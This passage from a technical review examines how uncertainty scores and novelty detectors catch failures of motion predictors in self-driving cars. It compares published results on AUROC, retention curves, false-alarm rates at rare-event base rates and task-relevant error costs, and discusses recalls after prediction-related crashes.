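The best score also depends on what kind of failure a car needs to detect. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shao, Xu and colleagues compared several scores on a predictor that first classifies a road user's manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping, then predicts a path for each manoeuvre. They trained five copies of the predictor on recordings from a signalised junction in China and tested them there and at junctions in Bulgaria and the United States.

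The first stage failed when it classified a manoeuvre wrongly. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating these failures from correct classifications. The first three scores are the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty defined earlier.

| Score | Junction in China | Bulgaria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.792 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
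| Epistemic part (disagreement) | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.752 |
| Low probability of the top manoeuvre | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.793 |

Disagreement was the worst predictor of errors at all three junctions, but it changed most clearly in the new places. Its average rose from 0.068 in China to 0.100 in Bulgaria and 0.148 in the United States, but total uncertainty fell slightly in Bulgaria, from 0.318 to 0.299. A developer would therefore choose disagreement to detect that a car had entered new territory, and one of the other scores to catch wrong classifications.

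The simplest score, a low probability for the top manoeuvre, tracked prediction errors as well as any other. This is consistent with the earlier finding that path probabilities reveal little about unfamiliarity. An even split between left and right is a poor sign that a scenario is unfamiliar, but a classifier that has to pick one of them will be wrong about half the time.

An evidential version of the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.912 with a single network, compared with about 0.87 for single ordinary networks, but its classifications were less accurate. Shao and colleagues plotted accuracy on the remaining cases as they discarded the most uncertain ones, and the area under that curve was 0.978 for the evidential network and about 0.988 for the ensemble. They suspect that the penalty term in evidential training reduced accuracy on the main task.

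For the second stage, Shao and colleagues scored each scene by how widely the predicted positions spread. They discarded the most uncertain predictions and averaged the error over the rest. In this variant of the retention curve, discarding predictions in random order gives a flat line. The table gives the share of the possible gain, calculated as in the five-scene example. Trajectron++ and PGP are published predictors that the researchers tested on nuScenes.

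| Predictor | Test data | Error of the best path | Mean error of all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, ensemble | Junction in China | 73% | 81% |
| Two-stage, ensemble | Bulgaria | 66% | 74% |
| Two-stage, ensemble | United States | 62% | 75% |
| Trajectron++, single | nuScenes | 73% | 91% |
| Trajectron++, ensemble | nuScenes | 78% | 92% |
| PGP, single | nuScenes | 24% | |
| PGP, ensemble | nuScenes | 27% | |

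The score that works well on Trajectron++ is of little use on PGP. PGP draws many candidate paths and then clusters them, and Shao and colleagues suspect that these steps distort the spread of the predicted paths. Clustering keeps paths that differ from each other, so the output may be widely spread even when the predictor rated one path as clearly the most likely. Clustering the paths from all five networks together did not help much. Developers therefore can't assume that an uncertainty score will still work after they change the predictor.

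The figures in the last column are high partly because, when ten predicted paths spread widely, most of them must be far from the true path, whichever way the car goes. The error of the best path is a harder test of the signals.

Disagreement did better in the second stage than in the first. At the Chinese junction, the spread among the five networks achieved 73% of the possible gain, compared with 64% for the spread among manoeuvres. But the researchers measured disagreement on the paths for the manoeuvre the road user went on to make. A car would have to calculate disagreement before that manoeuvre happened, so its score could be less useful.

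### Warnings before a simulated crash

Filos and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises before a crash. They let planners drive in the unfamiliar parts of their simulator, collected 50 scenes in which each planner crashed, and measured its uncertainty four seconds before impact. The variance across their ensemble was a useful warning, but the negative log-likelihood from a single model was not.

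Each planner supplied its own crashes, so this was not a direct comparison on the same scenes. The result also appears only as a plot, without a false-alarm rate. The researchers later used the variance to decide when to call a human driver. They set the threshold to allow a chosen share of missed warnings, which does not limit how often the car calls the driver unnecessarily.

This variance was useful here, although Distelzweig and colleagues found that it hardly correlated with minADE. Their scenes were mostly ordinary, whereas Filos and colleagues' planners crashed in situations missing from the training data, where the models should disagree most. The variance may have reflected the unfamiliar road more than the approaching crash. Comparing crashes with safe runs through the same roundabouts would test this.

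De Vita and colleagues used the gradient score described earlier to compare crashes with safe runs. They trained a driving policy by trial and error in a simple simulator. They then collected 10,000 safe runs to train the monitor on normal motion. The test set had 1,000 other safe runs and 1,000 that ended in a collision. For the collisions, they took the score one second before impact. The table gives the AUROC.

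| Monitor | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the track | 0.999 | 0.643 | 0.851 |
| Fill in hidden positions | 0.999 | 0.655 | 0.858 |
| Isolation forest | 0.991 | 0.679 | 0.911 |
| Gradient score | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.958 |

An isolation forest is a standard detector that scores an example by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. All four monitors worked at merges, where crashes looked very different from safe driving. At intersections, only the gradient score worked well, and it did far better there than the 0.71 it reached on *Shifts*.

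Many of the shifted scenes in *Shifts* contain ordinary driving, whereas every scene that counts as unfamiliar in the crash test comes one second before a collision, when the vehicles are already close and may be moving abruptly. A simple rule based on distance and closing speed might recognise many of these situations, but the comparison does not include one. The paper also does not specify when in a safe run the score was taken. If the score usually came from a quiet moment, the test would be easier than distinguishing a crash from a near miss.

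A one-second warning also leaves little time to brake. One second before impact, a car travelling at constant speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle is $v\times1\,\text{s}$ away from it, and it needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop with deceleration $a$. With hard braking of 8 m/s², it can stop in time only below 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. If half a second passes before the brakes act, the limit falls to 29 km/h. An equally reliable warning four seconds ahead would leave time for a gentler response.

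Both tests monitor the software that drives the car, so neither shows that the signals would warn of a crash caused by a wrong prediction about another road user.

### Checking both the scene and the plan

In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues combine a novelty detector with an estimate of whether the car's own plan is dangerous. The four resulting groups are similar to those at the start of this section, but the second distinction is between certain and uncertain plans instead of right and wrong predictions.

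| | Certain plan | Uncertain plan |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unfamiliar scene | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The novelty detector is a density model of the scene features. Instead of a stack of coupling layers, it uses a learned velocity field $u_t$ that moves a feature vector $z_1$ continuously back to a point $z_0$ in a simple mixture of Gaussians. Its log-density is

$$\log p_1(z_1)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1\nabla\cdot u_t(z_t)\,dt,$$

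where the integral corrects for changes in volume, as the determinant does in DECODE's flows.

To estimate danger, the method covers the car with circles of radius $R$ and measures the distance $d$ from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge at every step of the plan. The distance is negative if the centre is inside an obstacle or off the road. A distance below $R$ incurs a penalty of $e^{R-d}-1$ for obstacles and $R-d$ for the road edge. With $R=1$ m, for example, the penalty at $d=0$ is about 1.72 for an obstacle and 1 for the road edge.

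| Distance $d$ | Obstacle penalty | Road-edge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0 m | 1.72 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 m | 3.48 | 1.5 |

The method sums the penalties over all the circles and averages the total over the plan. In training, a plan whose average exceeds a threshold counts as a violation, and a network learns to predict these violations. They provide many more training examples than crashes would, but they reflect the geometry of planned paths rather than what happened when a car followed them.

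As printed, the formula for the last step adds the predicted danger to the planner's confidence in its chosen path, so a more confident planner would get a higher danger score. The paper normalises both terms first, which may reverse the sign.

Wang and colleagues report that both parts outperformed earlier methods on nuPlan, on recorded paths and in simulation. The four-way rule can still accept a wrong plan, for example when the planner confidently but wrongly predicts that another car will yield at a familiar junction and the geometry looks safe. It would also reject a sensible, confident plan on an empty road in a new city. If each of the two detectors independently flags 1% of safe scenes, the combined rule wrongly flags almost 2%.

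### When dangerous scenes are rare

Most of these crash tests contain far more danger than real traffic does. In Li and colleagues' test on simulated conflicts, for example, a fifth of the scenes were conflicts. DECODE's 504 detections and 25 false alarms there correspond to a detection rate of 98.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1.27%. If a share $r$ of all scenes are conflicts, the share of alarms that are right is

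$$\frac{0.982\,r}{0.982\,r+0.0127\,(1-r)}.$$

| Conflicts | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 scenes | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

If one scene in 10,000 contained a conflict, there would be almost 130 false alarms for each conflict detected. The gradient score would also give mostly false alarms if crashes were that rare. If its scores for safe and crash runs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.961 means an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect about 57% of crashes. With one crash in 10,000 runs, about 0.6% of its alarms would be for actual crashes.

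At that rate, half of DECODE's alarms would be right only if its false-alarm rate fell to about one in 10,000. The test is too small to show a false-alarm rate that low, because even with no false alarms in its 1,976 normal scenes, the true rate could be as high as 15 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 normal scenes with no false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. In DECODE, an alarm only makes the car use the decoder trained on conflicts, which may still predict normal traffic reasonably well. If every alarm instead triggered hard braking, a car that evaluated a new scene every ten seconds would brake without cause four or five times an hour.

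DECODE had already learned from such conflicts, so its test shows only whether it recognizes a familiar kind of conflict. To test whether it detects unfamiliar ones, Li and colleagues would have to withhold the conflicts from training and check whether the flow for normal driving gives them a low density. That test would be harder and closer to the situation of a car that encounters a new kind of dangerous driving.

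### Wrong predictions on real roads

Three recalls in the United States followed crashes involving wrong predictions of another vehicle's motion. In April 2023, Cruise recalled 300 vehicles after one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. In its recall report, the company attributed the crash to an inaccurate prediction of the bus's movement. In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software of 444 vehicles because two of its cars in Phoenix had hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. In May 2025, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after a robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had approached from the side and stopped. The robotaxi had predicted that the car would keep moving.

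Only the crash with the towed pickup clearly involved an unfamiliar scene. A vehicle that faces one way and moves the other should be rare in any training set, so a density model might have flagged it if the encoder preserved the mismatch. The other two crashes look more like wrong predictions in familiar scenes, since articulated buses are common in San Francisco and drivers everywhere edge forward and stop. A novelty detector would tend to miss such errors.

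This is only a guess from the descriptions, because the recall reports contain no readings from a novelty detector. The reports are evidence that wrong predictions cause crashes, but not that such a detector would have prevented those crashes. The same is true of the March 2025 crash of a Xiaomi SU7 that killed three people, which Wang and colleagues cite as a reason for their work. Their experiments do not include that crash.

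Shared information might have helped in Phoenix even without a novelty detector. The first car's failed prediction was a sign that the pickup was unusual, and a warning to nearby cars could have reached the second car before that car got to the pickup. A single car's change detector would have been less useful because it needs several bad forecasts before it raises an alarm.

### Errors that change the car's plan

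The size of a prediction error does not show whether the error is dangerous. For example, a prediction could be wrong by 6 m because a car behind the self-driving car turned off unexpectedly, and a perfect prediction would not have changed how the self-driving car drove. But a 1 m error could cause a crash if a car at a side road stops further forward than predicted, with its bonnet in the lane.

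One way to measure the difference is to compare the plan the car chose with the best plan it could have chosen. If $c(u,y)$ is the cost of plan $u$ when the other road users follow paths $y$, and $\hat u$ is the plan the car chose on the basis of its predictions, the harm from the error is

$$c(\hat u,y)-\min_u c(u,y).$$

Suppose slowing down always costs 2, and keeping speed costs 0 if the lane is clear and 100 if it is blocked.

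| Situation | Prediction error | Chosen plan | Cost | Best possible cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car behind turns off | 6 m | Keep speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The car at the side road blocks the lane | 1 m | Keep speed | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| The car at the side road stops 1 m short of its predicted position | 1 m | Slow down | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last two errors are the same size, so minADE scores them equally, even though one causes a crash and the other a small delay. It ranks the harmless error behind the car as the worst of the three. An uncertainty score trained to match minADE would rank the errors the same way.

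Farid, Veer and colleagues built a detector around this idea in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). It works out how prediction errors affect the cost of the car's plan and raises an alarm only when the effect is harmful. REDOUBT's penalties have a similar advantage because they depend on how close the planned path comes to an obstacle. Ignoring harmless errors should also reduce unnecessary alarms.

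The disadvantage is that the alarm then depends on the planner. The 1 m error at the side road affects a planner that leaves half a metre of clearance but not one that leaves two metres. Developers would have to recalibrate the detector whenever they changed the planner, even if the predictor stayed the same. They would also need to record the harmless errors, because the wrong prediction about the car behind may affect the self-driving car's plan if it later has to change lanes.
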